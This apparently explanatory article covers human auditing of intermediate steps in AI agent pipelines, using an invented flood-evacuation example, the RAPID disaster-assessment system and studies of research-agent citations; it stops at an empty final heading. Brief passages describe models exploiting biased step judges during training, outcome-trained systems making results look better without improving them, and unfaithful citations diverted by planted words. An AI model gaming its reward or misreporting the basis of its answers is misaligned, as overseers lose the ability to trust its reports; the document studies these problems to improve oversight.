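# Human auditing of intermediate steps in AI agent pipelines

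## Agent pipelines and the points where a person can check them

An AI agent carries out a task over several steps, choosing its actions and using tools such as a search engine, a mapping program or a code editor. In an agent pipeline, designers split the task into stages, and the agent or tool at each stage passes its output to the next. Anything a stage produces before the final answer is an intermediate output. A person auditing intermediate steps examines these outputs and can correct one before later stages use it.

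The alternative to checking intermediate steps is to read the final answer and decide whether to trust it, which is roughly what chatbot providers advise their users to do. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this cannot reliably catch agents' errors, because many leave no sign in the output, so people have to supervise while the system runs. They also doubt that people can do this, because the material arrives faster than anyone can review it and long use of automated systems weakens the skills that reviewing requires.

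### A flood in four stages

In an invented example, a river has burst its banks and a coordinator needs a bus route to evacuate a care home. The first stage of the pipeline finds recent aerial images of the town, the second marks the flooded roads, the third retrieves the county's evacuation guideline, and the fourth uses the map and guideline to recommend a route. Real systems have a similar structure. *RAPID* (2026) describes four agents that turn disaster imagery into a damage report, each building on the previous agent's results.

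Suppose stage two misses the water in an underpass because trees cover it. No later stage uses the photographs. Stage four receives a map that shows the underpass as dry, so it reasonably routes the bus through it. The coordinator reads a street name, a distance and a driving time, but a correct recommendation would look the same.

The run leaves several records that could have exposed the mistake. One is the annotated map, a map or image marked with what the system detected, such as flooded roads or damaged buildings and their severity. Someone who knows the town can spot missed water, a shadow that the system mistook for water, or a mark on the wrong street. Omissions are harder to spot, because an unmarked road looks the same whether it is dry or the detector missed the flooding. The reviewer needs the original photograph and the date it was taken alongside the map.

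A retrieved reference is a document or passage that the system fetched and either used or cited as evidence. A person who opens it may find that the guideline is ten years old, that it belongs to the neighbouring county, or that the passage doesn't cover care homes. Opening the reference doesn't show whether the search missed a better document.

The third kind is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons toward an answer. A reader might notice in it that stage four left out the bus's height, or assumed that a road open at noon is still open at six. But a trace may have low faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually determined the answer, so a tidy argument may have had little to do with the model's choice. An advantage of maps and documents is that a person can compare them with something outside the model.

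Engineers usually record a run in an execution trace, which includes its plans, actions, tool results, screenshots and any reasoning trace. A complete trace is useful to an investigator who has hours to read it, but much less useful to a coordinator who has to act quickly.

### Four moments of checking

A system with a human in the loop waits for the person, while a system with a human on the loop continues unless the person stops it. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that people in different positions see different information, so "human in the loop" should not be treated as a safeguard that a system either has or lacks. The flood pipeline has four such positions.

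The coordinator can approve the plan before anything runs. She sees a list of intended steps and no results, and she can still change everything with almost no effort. She might notice that the plan never checks bridge heights, but she cannot spot the underpass because the map does not exist yet. As Zhu and Cai put it, approving a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error. Even so, when Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at a single company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, several judged an agent's finished work largely by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it.

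A checkpoint is a point where the pipeline stops until a person approves, corrects or rejects an intermediate output. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The designer can fix checkpoints in advance, the agent can request one when it is uncertain, or the program coordinating the agents can call one when it detects unusual behaviour or rising cost. The underpass error is easiest to correct at a checkpoint after stage two, where the coordinator sees the marked map and can draw in the missing water before the mistake reaches stage four.

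Stopping at every step is not a solution, because the whole run then waits on one person, whose attention declines after approving many mostly harmless requests (approval fatigue). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that nobody can approve every action in a long chain, and recommends matching human decisions to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. By that standard, the pipeline should stop for a person to check the flood map, but probably not the image search.

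Watching a run with the power to interrupt it avoids the wait. The person sees outputs as they appear and can halt or redirect the run, but it continues unless they intervene, so an error can get through if they look away. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored runs this way, perhaps because most gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. One developer found that giving an agent fresh context midway did not get it back on track, and he had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over.

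A person who reviews after the run can see more than at any earlier point, including the whole record and the result, but can change the least. The coordinator can still reject the route if the bus has not left. If it has, she can only repair the damage and improve the next run. Zhu and Cai argue that when an agent asks after doing something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control. A late reviewer also tends to get a summary, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a concise summary can hide when the decisive action occurred.

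*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reacting to an agent's actions, live or afterwards, has structural limits, and that people should instead shape the conditions under which the agent acts. Permissions and hard limits belong in any sensible design, but they can't prevent every error. A rule that keeps a bus off roads marked as flooded won't keep it off a flooded road that the map shows as dry.

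### The arithmetic of reviewing stages

Suppose a pipeline has k stages, each stage gives a correct output with probability p independently of the others, and the final result is correct only if every stage is. The result is then correct with probability p^k. With four stages and p = 0.9, this probability is 0.656, so the pipeline fails about one time in three.

Now put a reviewer at every stage. Let c be the catch rate, the share of actual errors that the reviewer notices, and assume for simplicity that she repairs whatever she notices. Let f be the share of right outputs that she wrongly alters. A stage can end up right in two ways: it was right and she left it alone, or it was wrong and she fixed it. Its reliability r is therefore

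r = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

With c = 0.6 and f = 0.02, the success rate is 0.882 + 0.060 = 0.942 per stage and 0.942^4 = 0.787 for the pipeline. Failures drop from about 34 runs in 100 to about 21. The inputs are illustrative, and the catch rate has to be measured in experiments with real reviewers.

Reviewers can introduce errors as well as catch them, which is easy to overlook. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar on oversight, lists human intervention among the sources of inaccuracy and bias. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the reviewer's job as signal detection, the branch of psychology that scores an observer on false alarms as well as hits. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of AI supervisors, builds the same trade-off into its instructions. The supervisor may replace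 one pending action during a run, and it loses credit both for letting the agent make a mistake and for breaking a run that would have succeeded.

Review improves a stage only when (1 − p)c is larger than pf. The more accurate the stage already is, the higher the catch rate c must be relative to the rate of wrong alterations f. At p = 0.9, c must be more than nine times f, which the reviewer above manages easily. At p = 0.99, it must be more than 99 times f. The same reviewer falls short of that and would lower the pipeline's reliability from 0.961 to 0.908.

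If this reviewer checks only the final answer, with c and f unchanged, the pipeline is right with probability 0.656 × 0.98 + 0.344 × 0.6 = 0.849, which is higher than when she reviews all four stages. One successful catch at the end makes up for any number of earlier errors, and she has only one chance to spoil a correct result. The case for auditing stages therefore depends on the claim that people catch far fewer errors when they see only the final answer, not on the number of checks. Here, stage-by-stage review is more accurate once the catch rate on the final answer falls below about 0.42.

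That claim is very plausible for the underpass. A street name and a driving time don't show that the pipeline missed the water, and even a coordinator who suspected a problem would have to work out which stage had failed before she could fix the route. The claim is false for other tasks. If someone can test the final answer directly, for example by sending a car to drive the route first, checking the final answer may work better and take less effort.

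Assuming independence leaves out several effects. Bad conditions affect all stages at once. A dark, cloudy image, for example, makes both the map and the route worse. If the four stages always failed on the same runs, the pipeline would be right 90% of the time instead of 66%, but its failures would be concentrated on the worst nights. The reviewer's errors also correlate with the machine's. Trees that hide water from the detector also hide it from her, so her catch rate is lowest where the detector is most likely to miss water. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong, also makes her more likely to repeat the machine's errors, because she sees the system's marks before forming her own view. The catch rate c is also unlikely to stay at 0.6 from the first review to the hundredth.

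The formula makes two further simplifications. It leaves out the second chance a reviewer gets when a later stage exposes an earlier error, for example when the route crosses the river where the map shows no bridge. It also counts all errors equally, although marking a dry street as flooded causes a detour, while missing the flooded underpass may lead to the loss of the bus.

### Process and outcome supervision

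Machine learning research in 2022 and 2023 explored supervising steps as a way to train models. *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, an April 2022 essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun, explains why their organisation, Ought, was committed to systems made of inspectable parts. The essay distinguishes process-based systems, which rely on task breakdowns that people can understand and direct supervision of the reasoning steps, from outcome-based systems, which learn end to end from feedback on final results.

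The essay uses a literature review on iron supplements as its example. The system clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks whether each is a randomised trial on a similar population, discards those that fail and summarises the rest. A person can judge each step without knowing the true answer. This supports the essay's first argument, that for long-range questions, such as the effects of a policy over decades, outcomes arrive too late to learn from. The second argument is that a system that learns from how good its results look will eventually find ways to make them look better without improving them. Ought conceded that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and expected strong pressure to use it.

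In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared a model trained on worked solutions (process feedback) with one trained only on final answers (outcome feedback). On grade-school arithmetic problems, the models gave wrong answers at similar rates, 22.3% and 23.5% respectively. But among solutions with correct answers, 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's contained a wrong step, though both figures are rough because human raters disagreed. One solution to a problem about face masks stated that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the correct answer, 12, so a person checking only the answer would have missed the error. Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and that process feedback suits other tasks.

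About six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder mathematics problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 individual steps in model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and the team trained a reward model to predict those marks. The reward model scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidate solutions solved 78.2% of the test problems. On new questions from science and mathematics exams, the reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers.

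Those models are several generations old, and later papers describe problems with the method. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that learned judges of steps have biases that a model can exploit during training. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out a more basic difficulty for agents, which is that the correctness of a single action, unlike that of a line of algebra, is often unclear until its consequences appear.

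None of this work put a person in charge of a live run, and the people who labelled steps had a much easier job than the flood coordinator. Lightman's labellers had the correct final answer, Uesato's had a full reference solution, and nobody was waiting for either group to finish. Each label was one of thousands used to improve future models, so a careless one did little harm, and even a good one did not correct the solution being labelled. The coordinator has no answer key, and both her corrections and her mistakes take effect at once.

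Lightman and colleagues briefly tried something closer to live correction. In an early phase, a labeller who found every candidate step wrong could write a better one, and the solution would continue from there. Many of these solutions made little progress or needed constant human attention, and the team switched to labelling finished solutions up to the first error. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes it as still an open question whether the success in mathematics carries over to fields with less clear-cut errors, such as medicine or law.

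### What a reviewer needs

A person placed at a checkpoint may not be able to do anything useful there. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, derives four conditions from that purpose, and defines an overseer as effective if and only if she meets all four.

Causal power means that the person overseeing a system can make a difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a procedure that ignores the person's input by default. An approve button for a route would be a pseudo-option if the pipeline had already sent that route to the driver.

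Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. A coordinator checking a route does not need to know everything, but she does need to see the photograph beside the map and to know the town. Showing intermediate outputs mainly improves epistemic access. A person can have either epistemic access or causal power without the other. For example, a coordinator who sees only the final route may have full authority to reject it but no grounds for doing so.

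Self-control means that the reviewer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines it, as does work dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. Fitting intentions mean that she wants to reduce the risk. An organisation can undermine these intentions without hiring anyone malicious, for instance by requiring a written justification for every override but not for approvals.

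On Sterz and colleagues' account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an overseer who lacks one of them is hard to blame when something goes wrong. Similarly, in the drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

The definition relies heavily on vague words like "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by arguing that different settings require different amounts of power and knowledge. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not try to say how much is enough.

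Too little time can remove two of the conditions at once. A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and nobody can use an override that stays open for a fraction of a second. The important limit is the decision window, the time between the first usable information and the last moment when acting still helps. For the care home, that might be an hour, which is enough to compare a map with a photograph. For some emergencies, it is minutes or seconds.

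## Annotated damage maps: the RAPID disaster pipeline

After a hurricane or an earthquake, officials need to know which buildings are damaged and how badly. Inspectors traditionally visit each building to record its condition, which is slow. In June 2026, researchers at Texas A&M University, the National University of Singapore and the University of Alabama published *RAPID*, whose four agents make a first assessment from satellite images and street-level photographs. The agents run on general-purpose commercial models, with no training on the disaster they are assessing. The evaluation gives separate results for each stage, so readers can see where errors start.

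### What each agent passes on

The perception agent looks at the images for one case and records the type of imagery, the kind of disaster, which images need restoring, a confidence score, and which agents should run next. Later agents receive this record in a fixed format instead of a free-form description, so a person can read it in seconds.

The restoration agent tries to make poor images clearer. It scores each flagged image as

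Q = 0.4C + 0.4S + 0.2(1 − N)

where C is contrast, S is sharpness and N is how unnatural the image looks, all on normalised scales. It then compares three candidate versions. One comes from a fixed set of filters, one from filters that a planning model selects, and one from Google's Gemini, which generates an enhanced image. The best candidate goes forward only if its score improves on the original's. Otherwise the original does.

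The original image stays in the record even when a restored version goes forward, and the next agent and any human reviewer can open it. It is kept because Q measures how clear a picture looks, not whether it is accurate. A generative model that smooths a grainy wall might also smooth away a crack, and the score could still rise. Gemini's versions were also not reliably clearer. They raised the average score from 0.75 to 0.79 on hurricane street views but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.57 on a set of 14 wildfire photographs. *RAPID* recommends that a deployed system run damage recognition on both versions and send cases with large discrepancies to a person. The evaluation did not include this checkpoint, but it would be sensible because it would call on the expert only when restoration changes the answer.

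The damage recognition agent assigns a severity level and lists visible objects such as debris, fallen trees and downed power lines. It can also draw boxes or outlines around them, giving the reviewer an annotated image to check. The agent picks the level with the highest confidence but passes on the confidence for every level, so a reviewer can tell a clear "severe" from one that scored only slightly higher than "moderate".

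Finally, the reasoning agent writes a report from the images, the two earlier records and a prompt with knowledge about recovery. Its instructions require it to keep observed evidence, inferred risk and recommended action separate.

For each case, RAPID stores an audit record that links the original images, the images it selected, the perception and damage outputs, the change in quality from each restoration method, the report, and the automatic and human scores. An investigator who finds a false sentence in a report can trace it to the stage that introduced it. *RAPID* also advises users to archive prompts, model versions and call dates, because commercial models change and a later run may give a different result. The record includes reviewers' scores but has no field for corrections they made at intermediate stages.

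### Accuracy at each stage

The test sets are small, and the researchers give approximate 95% confidence intervals for the best model on each.

| Task | Test set | Best accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard type | 188 photographs of mixed hazards | 0.92 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Severity, three levels | 150 pairs of satellite and street-level images, hurricane | 0.627 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Severity, three levels | 150 pairs of street-level images before and after a hurricane | 0.591 | 0.51–0.67 |
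| Severity, five levels | 295 wildfire photographs | 0.590 | 0.53–0.65 |

The hazard figure doesn't show how poorly the agent recognised earthquakes. Recall, the share of actual earthquake photographs that the agent labelled as earthquakes, was between 0.50 and 0.58 depending on the model. *RAPIDMap*, a September follow-up by Yang and Zou (2026), gives the number of earthquake photographs as 36, so the models missed 15 to 18 of them. When the agent answered "earthquake", it was right at least 91% of the time. A reviewer looking for missed earthquakes should therefore check the photographs with other labels.

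The 0.92 also seems to depend heavily on hurricanes. Yang and Zou's breakdown of the 188 photographs contains no hurricanes, yet both papers report hurricane results. Multiplying their count for each of the other five hazards by the best model's recall gives about 162 correct answers out of 188, or 0.86. Adding roughly 150 hurricane images, which the agent almost always recognised, would raise the average to the published 0.92. The same calculation reproduces the published averages for the other two models.

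Severity is much harder to judge. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, matched the reference label in 94 of the 150 satellite and street-level pairs. Combined with *RAPID*'s measure of how many levels off each answer was, this implies that only about one of the 56 wrong answers missed by two levels. On the five-level wildfire scale, the best model's wrong answers were off by about 1.6 levels on average, so many missed by more than one level. All the models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

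Three doctoral students in geography looked at the images and then scored a sample of the finished reports from 1 to 5. A language model scored them on the same scale. Both gave most models about 4 or more for factual consistency and for plausible explanations of cause. Action feasibility, or how practical the recommendations were, typically scored only 2.0 to 2.8. The students agreed fairly well overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), but less well on action feasibility, at 0.68. *RAPID* attributes this to the importance of local conditions, which the images don't show.

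A report can evidently seem consistent with a photograph even though the severity stage often picks the wrong level, which is a reason to check the severity label itself. But the reviewers scored only finished reports. *RAPID* lists human-in-the-loop validation as future work, and nobody tested experts intervening during a run, so how often they would catch errors at any of the four stages has not been measured.

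### An earthquake labelled as a hurricane

Suppose an earthquake brings down the brick front of a shop, and the perception agent labels the scene a hurricane. This example is based on the system's design, not a recorded run, because RAPID has no severity or report results for earthquake images.

After the first stage, an expert would see the photograph beside the word "hurricane", a confidence score and the planned route. Anyone who knows the disaster was an earthquake can correct the word immediately, and this is the only judgement in the pipeline that requires almost no skill in reading images.

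The restoration agent receives the wrong label, but its quality score doesn't use the label. The expert would see the original image and perhaps a sharper copy, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

The damage recognition agent would probably mark the debris and the damaged building correctly. *RAPID* evaluates five kinds of object, which suit a storm: damaged buildings, debris, downed power lines, fallen trees and flooded areas. None of these labels indicates a leaning wall or a crushed ground floor. An expert who compared the boxes with the photograph would find them all in the right place and might well approve the stage.

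The reasoning agent would then have to explain the debris. In a published example from a real hurricane, Gemini-3-Pro attributed piles of debris to storm surge and recommended clearing them quickly, treating mould and rebuilding at a higher elevation. A report on the shop could follow the same pattern. The agent also receives the images and might detect the contradiction, but nothing in the design requires it to check the label. The expert would have to notice what the report left out, such as a warning that an aftershock could bring down the rest of the wall on the crew clearing the street.

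*DisasterAgent* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error. A general-purpose model given satellite images from before and after an explosion misidentified the explosion as a tsunami, then described coastal erosion and a changed shoreline that did not exist. Its report scored 0 out of 5 for factual correctness. The model produced the whole report in one step, so nobody could have corrected the hazard type before the model described the damage.

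*RAPID* gives planning estimates for how long each stage takes. For one satellite image and one street-level photograph, they are:

| Stage | Estimated seconds |
|---|---|
| Perception: image type, hazard and plan | 7–22 |
| Restoration: quality check only | under 4 |
| Damage recognition, including a one-second pause | 7–19 |
| Report | 3–10 |
| Total without restoring an image | about 17–55 |

Most cases would take longer, because the agent restored 141 of 150 satellite images in this test set. Restoring one image by both the planned and the generative method adds 9 to 35 seconds, bringing the total to about 26 to 90 seconds.

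Correcting the label after the first stage means changing one word, but after the report it means rerunning the last two agents, which takes 10 to 29 seconds, and reading a second report. The rerun time matters less than the expert's attention and anything a crew has already done because of the first report. It would take even less work for the coordinator to enter "earthquake" once for the whole event. Checking the hazard photograph by photograph makes sense mainly when hazards overlap, for example when an earthquake starts fires.

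The estimates exclude human review. At one minute per case, an expert would need almost 17 hours to check 1,000 cases. Several reviewers could do this during a damage survey that lasts days, but wildfire cameras and earthquake alerts allow only minutes or seconds for review.

### From a report to a map

In RAPIDMap, a mapping agent takes the reasoning agent's place at the end of the pipeline. It attaches the results to geographic coordinates, aligns the satellite and street-level views and produces files for mapping software. A conventional damage map shows a point and a damage status for each building. RAPIDMap adds a hazard type, a list of detected objects, a confidence score and recovery recommendations to each point.

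Putting the cases on a map lets a reviewer compare neighbours. The reviewer can spot one hurricane label in a street full of earthquake labels, or one destroyed house in an undamaged row, without opening the photographs, and can start with these cases instead of reading every record in order. The method works badly for errors that affect a whole area, such as those caused by a satellite image too blurred to show roof damage, because the neighbours' labels will all be wrong in the same way.

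Mapping also introduces a new kind of error: a correct label can be placed on the house next door, which a reviewer can't detect from the photograph alone. Yang and Zou assessed the mapping agent by having people and a language model score its reports, which does not test whether the points are on the right buildings.

### Three other ways to make steps traceable

A person can use RAPID's record to find the stage that failed, but software can catch some failures before the next stage starts. *GeoFaham* (Danish, Hacheme and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built mainly at Microsoft, that answers questions such as which hospitals are near a wildfire. A coordinating agent keeps one ledger for the facts and plan and another for progress, and a shared store holds every map and table that the specialist agents produce.

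Before each step, the coordinating agent checks that the earlier steps are complete, that every input exists in the store and not just in the plan, and that the inputs are compatible, for example in their coordinate systems and dates. These checks stop an agent from continuing with a flood map that an earlier step failed to produce. They would not catch the earthquake mislabelled as a hurricane, because "hurricane" is a valid entry in the hazard field.

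On 40 disaster tasks, a language model judge gave GeoFaham a score of 0.940 and the best general coding agent 0.879. GeoFaham's largest gains were in choosing the right data and keeping track of place and time. It took an average of 170 seconds per task. People corrected intermediate steps only when preparing the reference answers. For each task, a language model proposed a workflow, and an expert checked every step and fixed factual errors before moving on to the next. This is close to the auditing a live pipeline would need, except that the expert was not responding to an emergency.

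*GeoDisaster* (Hasan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) makes the requirements for each step more explicit. Its coordinating agent gives each specialist a "contract" that specifies the subgoal, context, output type, required evidence, format and conditions for success or failure. Software can then flag a violation at the step where it occurs.

Their benchmark also measures how often agents reach correct answers by a different route from the reference solution. GPT-5.5 had an answer accuracy of 62%, but its sequence of tools matched the reference only 21% of the time. Hasan and colleagues conclude that agents often reach correct answers despite invalid tool use. Uesato and colleagues similarly found wrong steps behind correct arithmetic answers. The evidence from Hasan and colleagues is weaker, because a different sequence of tools is not necessarily wrong, which is why Danish and colleagues accept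 any valid route. When the benchmark judged individual steps, GPT-5.5 scored 96% for tool selection. Hasan and colleagues' own system matched the reference sequence 98% of the time, but they had trained it on examples from the same benchmark.

DisasterAgent is the most useful of the three for someone reading a finished report. Vision tools outline buildings, roads, water and other regions in images from before and after the disaster. A language model turns the changes into short claims, and a separate call to the same model checks each claim against the images and discards any with a confidence below 0.7. The report cites the remaining claims by number, and each citation leads back to the outlined regions. One flood report included the claim that a body of water had grown to about 2.2 times its former size, which a reader could trace to outlines of 79,039 pixels before the flood and 173,648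 after.

On one of the two benchmarks, 95% of reports contained at least one such citation, with an average of 3.4 per report. Li and colleagues point out that an auditor can look up the evidence for any claim in a constant number of steps. But the auditor still has to decide whether the outline follows the flood or a shadow, and the evaluation didn't measure how well or how quickly people do this. Citations also don't help with damage that the tools missed, since there is no claim to look up.

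### How far people agree about damage

All these designs assume that an expert who opens the image will know the right answer. That is usually reasonable for hazard type but much less certain for severity, partly because damage scales differ. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the European Union's Copernicus emergency mapping service uses the category "possibly damaged", which corresponds to "intact" in one research dataset and "minor damage" in another. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about the same roof only because they learned different scales.

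Measured agreement varies widely. In *A Multimodal, Multilingual, and Multidimensional Pipeline for Fine-grained Crowdsourcing Earthquake Damage Evaluation* (2025), two people who labelled 50 earthquake tweets reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67. *Decoding the Disaster* (2026) reports agreement scores of 0.915 and 0.949 between Gemini's overall severity ratings of ground-level photographs and those of two experts. In the same paper, the two leading models reached only about 0.60 on infrastructure damage, possibly because a photograph rarely shows whether a utility still works.

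The largest study of reviewers, *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026), analysed 74,128 building labels from nine disasters. One person labelled each building, a reviewer checked the label and a committee made the final decision. The committee's final labels differed from 37% of the initial labels from satellite images and 25% of those from crewed aircraft. Even after the reviewer's check, the committee changed 21% of the satellite labels, 14% of the crewed-aircraft labels and 7% of the labels from drone images, which were much sharper.

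If the committee was right, the single reviewer removed about 44% of the errors in both the satellite and aircraft labels, net of any errors the reviewer introduced. That is well below the catch rate of 0.6 in the flood example, even though these reviewers were not working during an emergency. The figure may not apply to RAPID, because nearly all the initial labellers were school students, and the reviewers were university students on the research team who were checking other people's labels, not a machine's. Professional damage assessors might catch more. The study supports using a second reviewer for satellite images before doing so for drone images.

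Even a committee can only judge what the image shows. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels for 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites had photographed after three hurricanes. The labels differed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels showed significantly less damage. The researchers had no ground inspections to determine which source was right, and floodwater inside a house may not be visible from above in either. An expert who checks a satellite-based damage map against the same satellite image may therefore confirm a label that a drone photograph would contradict. Street-level photographs help, which supports RAPID's use of two views.

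People have already lost their homes because of mistakes of this kind. After Hurricane Laura struck Lake Charles, Louisiana, in 2020, agencies used drone images in place of ground inspections. According to a National Academies study that Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues cite, people mislabelled the damage, and the agencies had some repairable houses demolished. The agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters. People made those errors without AI, and a person checking the same images at a RAPID checkpoint could repeat them. An expert's approval of an annotated image may be enough to decide where to send inspectors first, but not to decide which houses to demolish.

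## Retrieved references: auditing research agents source by source

An expert can check a damage map by looking at the photograph. A research agent searches for documents over several rounds and writes a report with citations, so checking its work means opening the documents. Doing so answers only some of the questions about a reference.

Suppose the flood coordinator asks a research agent whether care-home residents who use oxygen can travel on an ordinary bus. The agent answers that they can if a nurse is on board, and cites the county's evacuation guideline. There are four things she might want to know about the guideline:

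- **Existence:** is there such a document?
- **Support:** does it say what the agent claims?
- **Dependence:** did the answer depend on it?
- **Omission:** did the agent miss another relevant document?

The auditor clicks the link and the guideline opens, so the source exists. She finds the paragraph on oxygen, and it does require a nurse, so the source supports the agent's answer. But she can't tell from the paragraph whether the agent took its answer from there or recalled it from training and then attached a document that agreed. The list of sources also doesn't show that the county banned oxygen cylinders on ordinary buses last winter, because the agent didn't cite that amendment. She would have to do her own search to find it.

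Even when the document supports the answer, whether the answer depends on it matters if someone tries to correct the run. If the coordinator replaces the guideline with the amendment and reruns the last stage, an answer based on the document should change, but one from the model's memory may not.

### How references fail

Software can easily check whether a cited web page exists, so a reviewer's time is better spent on other checks. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses cited by ten models and agents. They counted an address as hallucinated if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy from any date. By this measure, the models hallucinated between 3% and 13% of their links. The rate was 10.7% for two "deep research" agents combined,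 which search in many steps and write long reports, and 4.8% for eight models that ran a single search. The two agents' individual rates were 13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's. When the team gave three 2025 models a link checker of 83 lines of code, the share of links that didn't load fell below 1%.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder than checking whether it exists. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on unsolved biomedical questions, found only about 35 fabricated identifiers among 4,863 citations, or 0.7%. It warns that checking only for existence would wrongly suggest that the citations were excellent, since a real paper may not support the claim attached to it. In a small spot check, non-experts flagged fewer bad citations than the language models that judged them. Agreement between people and models was weak to moderate, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.29 and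 0.51, which can be interpreted like Krippendorff's alpha. Many reviewers would struggle with a paper outside their field, although most coordinators can read an evacuation guideline.

Testing whether an answer depends on its cited source requires an experiment. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) points out that a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany can cite a document that says so without having used it. The citation is correct but, like some reasoning traces, not faithful. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe a model that named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer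 but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

Planted words diverted 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same small model by rewarding correct answers did about as badly. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. That conclusion goes further than their test, which measures how easily planted words can divert a citation, not how often a model cites an unused document in normal operation. To run this test, a coordinator would have to alter the documents and run the model again, so reading a list of sources isn't enough.

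### A research run, split into actions and claims

A list of cited sources doesn't show which documents the agent retrieved and then ignored, but a full record of the run can. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined such records for six agents: Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce. Most of the providers don't offer structured logs, so the team reconstructed each run from what the agent's web page displayed.

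The audit treats a run as a repeated loop of planning, searching and summarising. Software splits the user's request into separate restrictions, each plan into single actions and each summary into single claims, then checks each piece for errors. For example, a statement that a company has jobs in Menlo Park and Seattle becomes two claims, since one could be true and the other false.

| Stage | Error | Range across agents |
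|---|---|---|
| Planning | Ignores a restriction, such as "full-time" in a job search | 4–28% of restrictions |
| Planning | Takes an action that departs from the request | 0.4–4% of actions |
| Planning, later rounds | Bases an action on an earlier false claim | 0.2–2% of actions |
| Summarising | Fabrication: no retrieved document supports the claim | 10–15% of claims |
| Summarising | Misattribution: the cited document doesn't support the claim, but another retrieved document does | 7–21% of claims |
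| Summarising | Neglects relevant documents it retrieved | Score of 0.10–0.48, where 1 is the worst case |

The planning figures exclude Grok, which doesn't display its plans. All the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the test was designed to provoke errors. The team chose 75 of the 100 questions because they had caused the most errors in two other agents, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. Gemini answered all 25 of the altered questions.

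A reviewer who opens a cited document and finds no support for a claim can't tell whether the agent made the claim up or cited the wrong source. The reviewer needs to see everything the agent retrieved to know whether to delete the claim or replace the citation.

The neglect score partly measures omission, because it rises when an agent ignores a large, highly relevant group of passages while using less relevant ones. It can't detect a document the search never found. Zhan and colleagues found that agents relied heavily on what they retrieved early and used less of what they found later, even when it was more relevant. They also preferred information that appeared repeatedly. Among the most relevant groups of passages, the agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. This is a problem for the coordinator because the amendment might be a single document among many copies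 of the old guideline, and an agent could find it and still leave it out.

To see how errors carry forward, the team linked each error to any earlier error it seemed to follow from. A false claim could be linked to a later false claim that it logically implies, or to an action based on it, such as searching for the wrong person's publications. Only Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce displayed enough of their work for this analysis. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. Salesforce's errors came later, with over 40% in the last third.

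For Gemini and OpenAI, this supports putting a checkpoint after the first round of searching, when a reviewer can remove a false claim before the agent plans around it. But a logical link doesn't prove that one error caused the other, and fewer than 2% of actions rested on a false claim. An early checkpoint would also have missed many of Salesforce's errors. A better model may not change this. When the team replaced Salesforce's GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 20 questions, the share of propagation in the last third fell only from 43.4% to 42.7%.

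### What a full human audit costs

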